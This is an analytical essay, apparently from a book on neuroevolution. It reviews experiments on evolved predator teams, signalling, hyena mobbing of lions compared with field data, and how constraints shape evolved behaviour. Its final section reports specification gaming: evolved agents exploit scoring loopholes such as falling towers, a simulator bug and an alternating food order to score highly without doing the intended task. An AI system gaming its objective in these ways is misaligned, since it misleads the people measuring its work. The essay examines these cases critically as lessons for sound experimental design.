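Predators without information about teammates evolved fastest even when all the networks were the same size. Yong and Miikkulainen tested this because a network with fewer inputs has fewer weights to tune, which could have explained the difference in speed by itself. They filled the unused inputs with random numbers, and these predators took about as long to evolve as they had with the small networks, because evolution could easily make a network ignore noise.

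The networks still responded to their teammates' positions. When the researchers moved the teammates and kept the prey in the same place, over 90% of the predators' actions changed. A predator that reacts to its teammates has to handle many more situations, particularly when the program keeps pairing it with new partners, whereas one that receives only the prey's position can specialise in one job.

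Another test supports this explanation. Yong and Miikkulainen started some networks with all the weights on the teammate inputs at zero, so the predators ignored their teammates at first but could evolve to use the information. Only 14% of these predators' actions came to depend on their teammates, and they evolved three times as fast as the usual networks with those inputs. The information had been harmful mainly because random starting weights made every predator react to its teammates from the beginning.

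Nolfi and Floreano's prey benefited from the extra information a camera gave them, but they had sensed very little before. Yong and Miikkulainen's predators always received the prey's position, which was all they needed.

### Coordinating through the prey

In a typical successful team without information about teammates, two chasers and a blocker worked as follows:

1. While the prey is off to one side, the chasers move east and the blocker moves west. The prey flees from whichever predator is nearest, until it is directly north of them.
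2. The chasers then pursue it northwards. The blocker stays in the prey's column, moving only sideways.
3. Because the grid joins at the edges, the prey eventually runs into the blocker from the other side, with the chasers behind it.

The predators can coordinate without knowing where the others are. When one predator moves, the prey moves too, and the other predators respond to its new position. Biologists call this kind of coordination through the environment stigmergy. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term for termites, which respond to the current state of the nest and therefore to other termites' earlier work.

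The roles probably arose by mutual reinforcement. Suppose one predator's neurons happen to make it tend to stay in the prey's column. Teams in which the other two chase northwards now catch the prey more often, so selection favours chasing in their populations. The more reliably they chase, the more useful the first predator's blocking becomes. When Yong and Miikkulainen put together three predators that had each evolved alone, all three chased the prey in the same direction and never caught it.

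Fixed roles worked against an erratic version of the familiar prey, but not against a prey with a different strategy. In the 2001 experiment, the researchers tested three teams of each kind against a prey that moved three cells at a time and went in a random direction half the time. The teams without information about teammates caught it from an average of 4.3 of the nine starting positions, compared with 2 for the teams that had it. Against a prey that always ran to the right, the averages were 1.3 and 0.

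Coordination without communication suits only some tasks. Yong and Miikkulainen expected predators to need communication if they had to get into position at the same time, as hyenas do when they mob lions, or if obstacles could keep one of them from doing its job.

### Can clones take different roles?

Evolving the predators in separate populations let each one specialise. Yong and Miikkulainen also evolved clonal teams, whose members received one another's positions, but only 3 of 100 runs solved the task. The three predators started next to one another with the same network and similar inputs, so they all made the same moves, and the teams rarely evolved a way to separate.

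Clones can still cooperate. Yong and Miikkulainen cite other experiments in which teams of identical robots divided up roles while moving in formation, or reassigned them when the task changed. Clones can do different things if their circumstances differ enough, and starting these predators far apart might have been sufficient. A clonal team also copes better with losing a member, because any other member can take its place, whereas a team of specialists may fail without its only blocker.

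### Small prey alone or large prey together

Yong and Miikkulainen's predators had to cooperate to catch prey. Spotted hyenas have a choice, since they can catch a gazelle alone but need help to catch a zebra. Rajagopalan modelled this choice in simulated experiments with three predators. The zebras moved as fast as the predators, and the gazelles moved at three quarters of that speed, so a predator chasing a gazelle in a straight line gained one cell every four steps.

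| Prey | Who received the reward | Teammates' positions | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 zebras | The catcher | Hidden | Little cooperation, and slowly |
| 4 zebras | Every predator | Hidden | Cooperation early on, with fixed roles |
| 4 zebras | The catcher | Visible | Cooperation, gradually |
| 4 zebras | Every predator | Visible | The fastest and most effective cooperation |
| 4 gazelles, 1 zebra worth 150 | Catcher for gazelles, every predator for the zebra | Visible | Hunting gazelles alone |
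| 4 gazelles, 1 zebra worth 450 | Catcher for gazelles, every predator for the zebra | Visible | Hunting the zebra together, then gazelles alone |

Sharing the reward and seeing teammates each helped, and the combination worked best. Predators that saw one another cooperated even when only the catcher received points. This makes sense because the prey runs towards the blocker, which may well make the catch itself. Rajagopalan compares these predators to hyenas, whose high-ranking members take a larger share of a joint kill.

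The last two experiments show how much the alternative to hunting zebras matters. A gazelle was worth 100 points to its catcher, so a team that caught all four earned about 133 points per predator. At the lower value, a zebra earned each predator 150. If a zebra hunt left no time for gazelles, it would have to succeed 89% of the time to be worth attempting. At the higher value of 450 points each, 30% would be enough. Early attempts at a group hunt are likely to be clumsy, so the higher reward could favour zebra hunting long before the predators were good at it. The actual threshold was probably lower, since the predators in the last experiment also had time to catch gazelles.

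Seeing teammates sped up evolution in Rajagopalan's experiments but slowed it down in Yong and Miikkulainen's. Rajagopalan suggests that predators can easily tell what their teammates are doing by watching a single prey, because it responds to all of them, whereas the movements of four prey are much harder to interpret because each moves away from its own nearest predator. This is plausible, but the networks also differed between the two studies, and Rajagopalan did not repeat the comparison with one prey.

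Another weakness is that each of Rajagopalan's curves may come from a single run. The value for each generation is an average of 6,000 hunts. The thesis's arms-race experiments, which used a similar set-up, had exactly that many hunts in one generation of one run.

### Stuck with the smaller prey

A group can cooperate well and still be inefficient. *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium* (Bernard, Bredèche and André, 2020) studied pairs of simulated robots that hunted "boars" and "stags". If both robots stayed in contact with the same prey for 800 time steps, each received 125 points for a boar or 250 for a stag. A robot hunting alone received nothing.

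If a share *p* of possible partners hunts stags, a stag hunter averages 250*p* points per hunt and a boar hunter averages 125(1 − *p*). Hunting stags is better only when *p* is above one third. In a population of boar hunters, the first robot to prefer stags has no partner and scores nothing, although everyone would score twice as much if they all switched.

Bernard and colleagues first evolved 30 populations for 3,000 generations with stags worth nothing, so that all of them hunted boars. They then restored the stags' value and evolved the populations for another 6,000 generations under individual selection, scoring each robot on its own hunts with several partners. In an arena with one boar and one stag, all 30 populations remained stuck hunting boars.

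In an arena with nine boars and nine stags, 12 of the 30 populations escaped. Here both robots had to prefer boars and also choose the same one. In the populations that escaped, the robots circled each other so that each kept its partner in view, and when one reached a prey, the other usually joined it. This behaviour also changed the outcome for a mutant that preferred stags, because its partner now tended to follow it.

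Suppose a mutant chooses a stag with probability *P*. If its partner ignores it and always hunts boars, the mutant expects

125(1 − P)

points per hunt, less than an ordinary boar hunter. If its partner always follows, the mutant expects

125(1 − P) + 250P = 125(1 + P)

and any increase in *P* pays off immediately. This matters because complete stag hunters almost never appear by mutation. Bernard and colleagues generated 100,000 mutants of a boar hunter. Only 192 hunted stags more than 1% of the time, and none hunted only stags.

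In a further experiment, a mutation could duplicate a robot's whole network, and the two copies then evolved separately. When two robots with duplicated networks met, the program made one use its first copy and the other its second. This gave the partners the difference that Yong and Miikkulainen's clonal teams lacked. A leader and a follower evolved in every population, and 22 of the 30 populations switched to hunting stags.

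Earlier theories held that populations escape such traps through luck or through competition between groups. Bernard and colleagues tested the role of luck with a selection method that relied more on chance. Stag hunting became common in about half of 12 populations, but the robots earned less than their boar-hunting ancestors because chance also spread harmful mutations.

These results support the strong form of Miikkulainen's thesis, since a harder coordination problem led some populations to a better solution. However, the benefit was a side effect, because selection favoured following a partner only for its help with boars. In the harder world without duplication, 18 of the 30 populations never escaped the poorer solution.

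### When signals evolve

None of these robots and predators could choose to send a signal. Signals are hard to evolve because signalling and responding are each useless without the other. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* (2020) describes this as the main challenge in evolving communication, since selection can easily remove either one before the other appears. In the baseline experiment of *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (2014), communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, even though it would have been useful.

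In *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms*, Werner and Dyer (1992) simulated females that could see nearby males but not move, and males that could move but not see the females. A female could send one of eight three-bit signals, and the pair reproduced if the male reached her cell. At first the males wandered at random. Signals soon evolved for the final step, where one correct response was enough for success, and then for positions further away. Each stage built on the one before, and the fixed difference between the sexes determined who would signal and who would respond.

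Li and Miikkulainen (2016) tested whether agents evolve signals when they have another source of the same information. Pairs of agents had to hunt or mate, and succeeded only if both were ready. Newborn agents first practised with their parents and learned a code through reinforcement learning. The program then paired all the agents at random and selected the most successful as parents. Agents that could sense directly whether a partner was ready did not evolve signals, even though a channel was available. When Li and Miikkulainen disabled this sense for one or both tasks, signalling evolved. Agents that needed signals for only one task also used them in the other.

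*Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (Charterton, Borg and Ekárt, 2026) tested whether foragers benefit from watching one another. Groups of 30 to 70 agents searched for food among poison. Each agent carried a beacon that showed its energy level and looked dimmer from further away. The researchers used NEAT to evolve networks with ten different combinations of inputs, in 20,000 runs of up to 120 generations. Agents gained 10 points for each food item and lost 10 for each poison item, and a run succeeded when an agent reached 150 points.

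Networks that received information about nearby items succeeded most often. Those that also received information about other agents came second, and those that received information only about other agents hardly ever succeeded. The best networks received only the position of the nearest item, not whether it was food or poison. Where food was twice as common as poison, an agent that ate everything still gained an average of 3.3 points per item. About a tenth of the successes among networks with information only about items and themselves came in the first generation, before any selection.

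Charterton and colleagues concluded that their world was too simple to show when social information becomes useful. The beacon was also a poor guide, because an agent with plenty of energy may already have eaten the food around it. But the result agrees with those of Yong and Miikkulainen and of Li and Miikkulainen that information about others is of little use when an agent can already work out what to do from its surroundings.

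A useful signal can harm its sender, since a robot that lights up beside food may attract competitors. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had colonies of robots that could emit light search for food in an arena that also contained poison. They varied whether the members of a colony were genetically similar and whether selection acted on individuals or on whole colonies. For each combination, they ran 20 repeats with 100 colonies of ten robots.

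Communication evolved readily when colony members were similar and when selection acted on whole colonies. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping similar robots, while colony selection rewards the signaller for its neighbours' success. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, deceptive signals evolved and the colonies found less food. Evolution also produced several different honest codes, some more efficient than others. Once a colony relied on one code, switching to a better one was difficult because a robot that changed its signals alone would mislead the others.

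## Hyenas driving lions from a kill: simulation and field data

The simulated predators that teamed up to catch prey risked only a wasted hunt. Spotted hyenas sometimes risk their lives by working as a group to drive lions from a kill, which biologists call mobbing. Lions weigh about 2.4 times as much as hyenas and, in Kenya's Maasai Mara reserve, cause at least 27% of hyena deaths with a known cause, according to *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action* (Montgomery, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023).

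Rajagopalan describes a typical mobbing. Hyenas that find lions at a carcass whoop loudly, which brings other hyenas. The hyenas greet and rub against one another, calling softly, until they are highly excited. They then advance on the lions shoulder to shoulder, calling loudly and leaving them a way out. If this works, the lions run and the hyenas eat. The zoologist Hans Kruuk reported in 1972 that hyenas can rarely take food from lions unless they outnumber them at least four to one.

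The spotted hyena's closest relatives (the brown hyena, the striped hyena and the aardwolf) don't cooperate like this. Rajagopalan, Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Factors that Affect the Evolution of Complex Cooperative Behavior*, describe mobbing as "still believed to be genetic". The simulations therefore use networks that evolve but don't learn during an animal's life.

### Twenty-seven years of encounters

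The biologist Kay Holekamp and her students have watched hyena clans in Kenya since 1988. Lehmann, Montgomery and colleagues (2016), in *Lions, hyenas and mobs (Oh my!)*, analysed the records of seven clans. They recorded an encounter when lions and hyenas were within 200 metres of each other, and an interaction when they came within 10 metres. Observers could count both species in 935 encounters. Of these, 410 became interactions, with a median of 14 hyenas and 3 lions present.

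A mob was defined as two or more hyenas approaching within 10 metres of a lion, usually side by side with their tails bristling. Hyenas formed 394 mobs, in about a fifth of the 761 encounters with more than one hyena. The median mob had four members and the largest had 28. When hyenas mobbed, they typically did so twice in the same encounter, and sometimes up to nine times, so they could often try again if the first attempt failed.

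When lions had the food at the start of an encounter, the chance that any hyena would eat at least 4 kg, a typical day's food, rose with the number of mobs the hyenas formed. But the number of mobs did not significantly affect which species had the carcass at the end, so mobbing may win hyenas a meal without driving the lions away for good. Hyenas also mobbed lions in 29 encounters with neither food nor dependent cubs nearby. Lehmann and colleagues suggest they may do this to find out how dangerous the lions are.

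The data only partly support the four-to-one rule. Hyenas did outnumber lions by more when they took the food than when they failed. But when Lehmann and colleagues allowed for other factors, neither the number of hyenas nor the number of lions predicted which species ended up with the food. The presence of adult male lions did matter. The rule also counts all the hyenas at the scene, most of which may not join the mob. Four to one therefore roughly describes the contests that hyenas win, but the simulations made it a strict requirement.

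### Ten hyenas and one lion

In 2020, Rajagopalan, Holekamp and Miikkulainen simulated ten hyenas and one lion on a grid of 100 × 100 cells with joined edges. The lion stayed at its kill and was likely to kill any hyena that came within 20 steps, but if four or more hyenas were within that distance at once, they drove it off. Hyenas that took part in the mob got the full reward, those that came within 20 steps afterwards got 80% of it, and all others got nothing.

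Each network received the distance and direction of the lion, and signals for whether at least three other hyenas were inside the circle and whether the lion had already been mobbed. The researchers had built the critical number into the inputs, so only a way of using it had to evolve. Rajagopalan explains in a podcast by Hunwick, *Artificial Intelligence Revs Up Evolution’s Clock*, that NEAT evolved a population of 100 networks and the program drew mixed teams of ten from it at random.

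Four kinds of behaviour evolved:

| Behaviour | What the hyena does | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taker | Runs straight at the lion | Dies, unless enough others arrive at the same time |
| Risk-evader outside the circle | Stays well away until others have mobbed the lion | 80% of the reward, or nothing if time runs out |
| Risk-evader at the circle | Waits at the edge until others have mobbed the lion | 80% of the reward, if a mob forms |
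| Mobber | Waits at the edge and enters together with others | The full reward |

A small network can easily produce running at the lion or staying away, and these behaviors appeared first. As risk-takers became more common, enough of them sometimes reached the lion together by accident. Crossover between risk-takers and risk-evaders then produced hyenas that approached the lion but stopped at the edge of the circle. After that, only the timing of entry still had to evolve.

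Waiting at the edge of the circle is an important stepping stone because it lets hyenas that arrive at different times enter together. Suppose four hyenas start 35, 48, 60 and 72 steps from the lion. If they all run straight at it, they enter the circle after 15, 28, 40 and 52 steps, and the lion can kill them one at a time. If they stop at the edge, all four are there by step 52 and can enter at once.

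Risk-takers may also have been necessary to start an attack. If the signal counted only hyenas already inside the circle, a team whose members all waited for the signal would never attack. The researchers could test whether mobbing depended on risk-takers by removing them in every generation and seeing whether mobbing still evolved.

It is unclear how quickly mobbing spread. According to Miikkulainen's textbook, 90% of the hyenas were mobbers after about ten generations, and they succeeded 90% of the time. Rajagopalan told Hunwick only that mobbing emerged within the first ten generations, which could mean that it had only just appeared by then. If the textbook's figures are right, the task must have been fairly easy, perhaps because the networks received a signal when three others were inside the circle.

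Small numbers of risk-takers and risk-evaders remained after 1,000 generations. Miikkulainen suggested to Hunwick that such minorities help a species survive if lions become stronger or weaker. But the simulated lion never changed, so selection could not have kept them for that reason. A simpler explanation is that mutation and crossover kept producing them from mobbers. They also did little harm to their teams, which usually succeeded with six mobbers out of ten. If 90% of the population are mobbers, 99.8% of randomly drawn teams have at least six.

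### What boldness costs

A simplified calculation shows how the rewards affect the choice between attacking and waiting. Suppose a hyena enters the circle when each of its nine companions is in place with probability *p*, independently of the others. It needs at least three of them to survive, and the chance of this is

q = 1 − (1 − p)⁹ − 9p(1 − p)⁸ − 36p²(1 − p)⁷

At *p* = 0.1, *q* is only 5.3%, so a hyena that attacks nearly always dies. At *p* = 0.5, it is 91%.

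A hyena that waits while the others drive the lion away needs four companions in place instead of three, and then gets only 80% of the reward. The chance of having four in place is 0.8% at *p* = 0.1 and 75% at *p* = 0.5. If the full reward is 1, attacking earns an average of 0.053 and waiting 0.007 at *p* = 0.1, compared with 0.91 and 0.60 at *p* = 0.5. Attacking is better whenever *p* is above zero, because any group large enough for a waiting hyena to be rewarded is also large enough for an attacking one, which gets the full reward.

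This is true only because death has no extra cost in the scoring. A hyena that dies gets nothing, but so does one that stays away for the whole run. Suppose instead that dying also subtracts *D* from the hyena's score. Attacking then earns an average of

q − (1 − q)D

At *p* = 0.1, waiting is better once *D* exceeds about 0.05, a twentieth of the reward for one kill. At *p* = 0.5, attacking remains better until *D* reaches about 3.5. Even a small penalty for death can therefore prevent mobbing from starting, but a population that already mobs can keep doing so under a much larger one.

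A real hyena that dies loses all its future meals and offspring, as in Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle. But real lions don't kill every hyena that comes close. Lehmann and colleagues report that mobbing hyenas often came within one or two metres of the lions, so each attack must be far less risky than it is for a lone hyena in the model.

The textbook concludes from the simulation that differences in boldness may be enough to explain mobbing without altruism (reducing one's own reproductive success to help others). But in this model, risk-takers lost nothing compared with hyenas that stayed away and got no food. The result therefore shows only that mobbing can evolve through boldness when risk-takers give up very little. Altruism might still be needed when an attack can leave an animal with fewer future offspring. Kin selection could not have helped much in the simulation, because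 the program drew teams at random and companions were no more closely related than competitors.

### An earlier model with a penalty for death

Rajagopalan had included a cost of death in a series of earlier simulations. These used clonal teams of up to ten hyenas, and the program added up the clones' scores. One clone's death could therefore benefit its own network if it helped the others enough. In the first versions with larger teams, the hyenas made a single choice between approaching the lions and avoiding them. If they approached, the probability that the lions killed them was

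K = (L/H − 0.25)/0.75

where *L* is the number of lions and *H* the number of hyenas. With one lion, this is 1 for a single hyena, 1/3 for two, 1/9 for three and zero for four. Above four hyenas per lion, Rajagopalan set it to zero.

Rajagopalan then let the hyenas move around for 500 steps and made the danger depend on how many were inside the circle. The penalty for each death was 10,000 points, and the reward for driving off the lion was 10,000 points per hyena. A hyena also gained five points for every step it survived inside the circle, which represented feeding on the kill. These teams hardly ever mobbed. To change this, Rajagopalan enlarged the circle, increased the rewards for mobbing and feeding, and gave the mobbing reward only to survivors. Teams of five or more hyenas then mobbed more often, but still rarely.

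In another experiment, Rajagopalan removed the penalty for death, though dead hyenas still missed later rewards and could no longer help their team. Mobbing had occurred only a few times with the penalty, in teams of ten, and became significantly more frequent without it. This fits the calculation above, in which how much a hyena loses by dying can determine whether mobbing gets started.

Rajagopalan suggested that a low penalty for death in the model could represent altruism or selection between groups, since one hyena's risk can benefit its whole clan. This makes the 2020 simulation weaker evidence that altruism is unnecessary, because that simulation had no extra penalty for death either.

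### How well the model matched the field data

Rajagopalan compared the clonal model with eight findings from the field and concluded that it reproduced five of them. The evidence is weaker than this suggests:

| Factor | Field data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More hyenas | More interactions and more mobbing | More time near the lion and more mobbing |
| More lions | No significant effect on whether hyenas mobbed | Not tested separately |
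| Adult male lions | More interactions, but hyenas less likely to end up with the food | A larger danger circle led to more time inside it and more deaths |
| Larger prey | More encounters, but no difference in mobbing rates | A larger reward led to more mobbing |
| Mobbing | Hyenas more likely to feed | Higher fitness |

The effect of hyena numbers is the most convincing match between the simulation and the field data. The simulation's rules made it safer to approach the lion in larger groups, but the networks still had to evolve to approach when it was safe, based on their teammates' distances from the lion.

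The result for male lions is much less informative. Rajagopalan represented them by making the danger circle larger, and a larger circle contains more hyenas even if their behaviour stays the same. With distance counted in steps, a circle with a radius of 10 covers 221 cells and one with a radius of 30 covers 1,861, so a hyena wandering at random would spend more than eight times as long in the larger one. The measures also differed. The field study recorded which species ended up with the food, while the model counted hyena deaths.

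The model and the field data differ on the effect of prey size. Lehmann and colleagues found that lions were more often present at larger kills, but hyena mobbing rates did not depend on prey size. In the model, mobbing tended to become more frequent as the reward increased, but this trend required careful tuning. When the initial reward for mobbing was too low, the hyenas avoided the lion. When it was too high and the reward for surviving was too low, they evolved to mob and continued even if the mobbing reward later fell. Rajagopalan tried several survival rewards and obtained the trend with 5 points.

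The higher fitness from mobbing was also partly due to the large reward Rajagopalan had set for it. The teams still had to evolve enough coordination to earn that reward without losing too many members.

Rajagopalan argues that the successful settings are informative because they show that mobbing evolves only under specific conditions, which may be why it is so rare. This argument reasonably supports the general conclusion that the benefits have to outweigh the risk. But agreement with the field data is weak evidence for the model when the researcher has adjusted the settings to produce it. A stronger test would choose the settings using some of the field findings, then check whether the model predicts the others without further adjustment.

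### Bold teammates and simulated emotions

To study differences between individuals, Rajagopalan selected the network whose clones interacted most with the lion and the one whose clones interacted least, and mixed copies of the two in teams of ten. No team with fewer than eight copies of the more aggressive network mobbed successfully, even though four or five hyenas inside the circle at the same time would have been enough. In those teams, the aggressive hyenas approached without coordinating and died. This suggests that timing matters as much as the willingness to attack.

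Rajagopalan also tried to model the excitement that precedes real attacks by giving the networks two extra inputs. "Fear" increased as the hyena got closer to the lion, and "affiliation" was 100 times the number of other hyenas within 20 steps. Adding these inputs did not increase mobbing, and may have reduced it slightly. With only these two inputs and no ordinary senses, the hyenas interacted with the lion significantly less.

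Both inputs were calculated from distances, and the networks already had most of this information from their other inputs. The failure is therefore little evidence about emotions in real hyenas. "Fear" is an example of what Melanie Mitchell calls a wishful mnemonic, because the input only measured how close the lion was, and nothing made the network respond to it cautiously.

### Greetings and social bonds

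A real hyena may learn from its companions' excitement which of them are willing to attack, something their distances don't reveal. Montgomery and colleagues looked for signs of this in 325 interactions between lions and hyenas, recorded in four clans from 1988 to 2016. Hyenas mobbed the lions in 42% of these interactions. They were more likely to do so when more hyenas were present, when there were no adult male lions, and when more hyenas had greeted one another. The number of lions made no detectable difference, so Montgomery and colleagues suggest that the ratio of lions to hyenas may matter less than researchers had thought.

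Among the hyenas present, females that had greeted another hyena in the previous five minutes had about three times the odds of joining a mob as females that had not. Greeting did not predict whether adult males joined. Both sexes were more likely to join when they often spent time with the other participants. Holekamp told Michigan State University (2023) that hyenas take both recent friendly behaviour and long-term relationships into account when they decide whether to mob.

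Greetings might increase *p*, the chance in the earlier calculation that each companion will be in place. This is speculative, and the field data cannot show that greetings cause hyenas to mob, since hyenas that are about to attack may greet more. General excitement is a less likely explanation, because aggressive interactions did not help to predict which hyenas would join.

Real hyenas also vary much more than the mobbers in the 2020 simulation. In 67% of cases, a hyena present when a mob formed did not join it. Of the 492 hyenas studied, 44 always joined and 189 never did, though some had only one opportunity. The other 259 joined some mobs but not others. Most hyenas therefore can't be classified as fixed risk-takers or risk-evaders, and a model in which each network always follows one strategy leaves out much of the behavior it needs to explain.

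The simulation is more realistic in giving latecomers most of the reward. Wild hyenas that joined a mob were more likely to feed in the next five minutes than those that stayed out, but Montgomery and colleagues found no such advantage over the whole encounter. But a wild hyena that joins risks death, which is far worse than missing a meal, so joining is harder to explain in nature than in the simulation.

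Kinship may partly explain why hyenas take the risk. Females were more likely to join when a larger share of the participants were their mothers, offspring or siblings, so kin selection may favour joining in those cases. But the average relatedness within a clan is only about 0.01, so by Hamilton's rule the benefit to an average clan member would have to be about a hundred times the helper's loss.

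## How changing one constraint changes what evolves

In one of Rajagopalan's hyena experiments, teams mobbed the lion more often when only the penalty for death changed. Comparisons like this are the best evidence that a constraint shapes what evolves. In similar comparisons, modules evolved when Clune and colleagues added a connection cost, and signals evolved when Li and Miikkulainen disabled a sense that had made signalling unnecessary. UT^2's improvement in the BotPrize is harder to explain, because its developers changed the filters, objectives and navigation system between contests.

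Miikkulainen's thesis also combines claims that need different comparisons:

| Claim | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint matters | The constraint, such as the amount of food | The opponents and the way networks improve |
| Competition matters | Whether the opponents keep adapting | The world and the way networks improve |
| Evolution matters | Whether networks evolve or learn by gradient descent | The world and the opponents |

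Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, scarce food might produce skilful foragers whether their networks evolve or learn, and two learning programs might start an arms race without any evolution.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose one population evolves where food is scarce and another where it is plentiful. If researchers test each population only at home, the scores will mostly reflect how much food there is. They need to test both populations in both worlds, as biologists do when they grow plants from two habitats in each other's soil. In an invented example, the agents gather these amounts of food:

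| | Tested with scarce food | Tested with plentiful food |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved with scarce food | 40 | 80 |
| Evolved with plentiful food | 25 | 90 |

Each population beats the other in the world where it evolved, so scarcity has produced specialists. If the agents from the scarce world had gathered 95 items where food was plentiful, scarcity would have made them better foragers in both worlds.

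Researchers also need enough runs, because evolution can go different ways from the same start. If a behaviour evolves in all three runs with a constraint and in none of three runs without it, the probability of a split that extreme by chance is still 10% under a standard test. With five runs of each kind, the probability is 0.8%. Playing thousands of test games with the same few evolved networks does not make up for having too few runs.

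The choice of test world can change the winner. Ge and Cheng made frozen networks compete in their arena and repeated each contest under three sets of starting conditions, two that allowed the cells to cooperate and one that let them attack. The same side won under all three in 17 of 45 cases, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The random starting positions changed along with the rules of contact, so Ge and Cheng could not tell which had altered the outcome.

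### Food in predator-prey contests

In 2010, Nitschke and Langenhoven varied both the amount and the distribution of food while predators and prey co-evolved. Distribution can affect such a contest even when the total stays the same. If 100 food items grow in ten patches of ten, a predator that can watch one whole patch from its hiding place sees a tenth of the prey's meals. If the items are far apart, it sees only a hundredth. Waiting beside food is therefore a much better strategy when food is patchy, and prey then have more reason to evolve caution about approaching it.

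The predators don't eat this food, so it can affect them only through the prey. To find out whether patchy food had produced better predators or just prey that were easier to catch, researchers would have to let predators from each world hunt the same prey.

### Relatedness and the timing of reproduction

In *Exploring the evolution of a trade-off between vigilance and foraging*, Olson, Haley and colleagues (2015) varied two constraints separately and together. They were testing the "many eyes" hypothesis that animals in groups can spend more time eating because others will warn them of predators.

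Each simulation lasted 2,000 steps. At every step, a prey either foraged, which earned one unit of food, or watched for predators. A predator appeared from time to time, chose a target at random and attacked ten steps later. The attack succeeded 10% of the time if the target had watched at least once during those ten steps, 30% of the time if only other members of the group had, and always if nobody had. Larger groups suffered more attacks, about five for every prey that started in the group, so prey did not become safer simply because the predator had more targets.

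These rules make shared vigilance valuable. If every prey watches 10% of the time, 41% of attacks on a lone prey succeed, compared with 17% of attacks on prey in a group of five.

Olson and colleagues used Markov networks as controllers instead of conventional neural networks. In these Markov networks, evolved rules set the probability of each action. The networks received no sensory input, so little more evolved than how often a prey watched.

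The first constraint was relatedness. Groups consisted either of clones or of different individuals drawn at random from the population. The second was when prey reproduced. In some runs, they reproduced throughout life, so any food they ate before dying counted towards their fitness. In others, they reproduced only at the end, so a prey that died earlier scored zero. A prey that foraged constantly until a predator caught it at step 1,000 would score 1,000 in the first case and zero in the second.

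Olson and colleagues ran each combination 100 times for 2,500 generations, with groups of 5, 10, 25 and 50.

| | Reproduction throughout life | Reproduction only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal groups | Vigilance evolved, and larger groups had higher fitness | Vigilance was highest, and larger groups had higher fitness |
| Mixed groups | No vigilance evolved | Vigilance evolved in small groups but almost vanished in groups of 50, which had lower fitness |

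Vigilance did not evolve without predators, and it declined gradually as Olson and colleagues made attacks rarer. This is strong evidence that predation caused the vigilance.

The collapse in large mixed groups is a tragedy of the commons. If each of 50 prey watches only 1% of the time, at least one of them will be watching before 99% of attacks, compared with about 40% in a group of five. A prey in the larger group that stops watching loses some of its own protection, but it hardly weakens the group's alarm, has more time to eat, and no longer helps its rivals survive. Once most prey have stopped watching, the group has no alarm. When Olson and colleagues let prey choose whether to join the group, clones spent most of their time together, while large mixed groups that reproduced only at the end nearly died out.

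The relatedness treatment also changed how accurately prey were scored. The program scored a clone on the average of all its copies in the group, but scored each member of a mixed group only on its own result. In groups of 25, luck therefore affected clones' scores much less, which would have made selection more accurate even if relatedness itself had no effect. Testing every prey from the mixed groups 25 times would remove this difference. Noisier scores alone are unlikely to explain the collapse, though, because members of small mixed groups also had only one score each and still evolved vigilance.

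In a further experiment, Olson and colleagues made prey compete for food. A prey that foraged in a group of *G* received

food = 1/(M × G)

where *M* sets how severe the penalty is. They describe M = 1 as a small penalty and found that it prevented grouping in every treatment except clones that reproduced only at the end. But at M = 1, a prey in a group of five gets a fifth of what it would get alone, and one in a group of 50 gets 2%. The experiment shows that severe competition for food can outweigh the benefit of shared vigilance. It does not tell us what happens if grouping costs a prey 5% or 10% of its food.

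The exceptional clones kept grouping even at M = 1,000, when foraging together yielded almost nothing. Since the penalty applied only to foraging, prey could in principle avoid it by keeping watch in the group and leaving to forage alone. If the clones did this, the penalty would have affected them very little.

### Constraints with loopholes

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose experiments produced unexpected results. In many of them, a rule the researchers wrote to represent a real limit or task had a loophole.

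Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and at first they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of walking. When a 20-metre tower topples around its base, its centre lands about 10 metres away, which gives an average speed of 1 metre per second without any control. Sims then let each creature settle before scoring began, so falling no longer counted.

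Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator calculated the motion of small bodies at longer intervals. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the lowest ones could sink into the ground between calculations. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, and the repeated pushes sent the robots vibrating across the floor. The simulation included gravity, friction and solid ground, but this error gave sufficiently small robots free energy. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, changed how the simulator set its intervals and added damping.

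The third case is the most worrying for research on intelligence because the score seemed to measure exactly what the experimenters wanted. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying networks that learn during their lifetimes, so they changed which objects were edible in every generation to make agents learn what to eat. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. The program had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of what had been right for the previous object. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order.

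Ellefsen and colleagues could have wrongly concluded from the scores alone that a changing environment had produced learning. Testing the networks on objects in a random order would have exposed the mistake immediately, which is another reason to test agents outside the environment where they evolved.

The organisers asked for surprising stories and chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how loopholes arise but can't be used to estimate how often they affect published results.

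### Constraints that are too harsh

Selection works only if some agents do better than others. Suppose an agent scores only if it reaches food, and one random network in a thousand does. A population of 150 will almost certainly include a successful network within 400 generations. If a harsher constraint lowers the chance to one in a million, the probability that any of the 60,000 networks succeeds is only 6%. Intelligent behaviour might score very well under that constraint, but evolution would have no successful network to start from. This is why Yong and Miikkulainen's predators first had to evolve against a prey that stood still.

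A less severe limit can slow evolution down and still lead to a new solution. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from 1996, when Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. After a change to the simulator, a bug disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. Evolution took five times as long, but the networks evolved to turn the elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, which swung the whole arm round.

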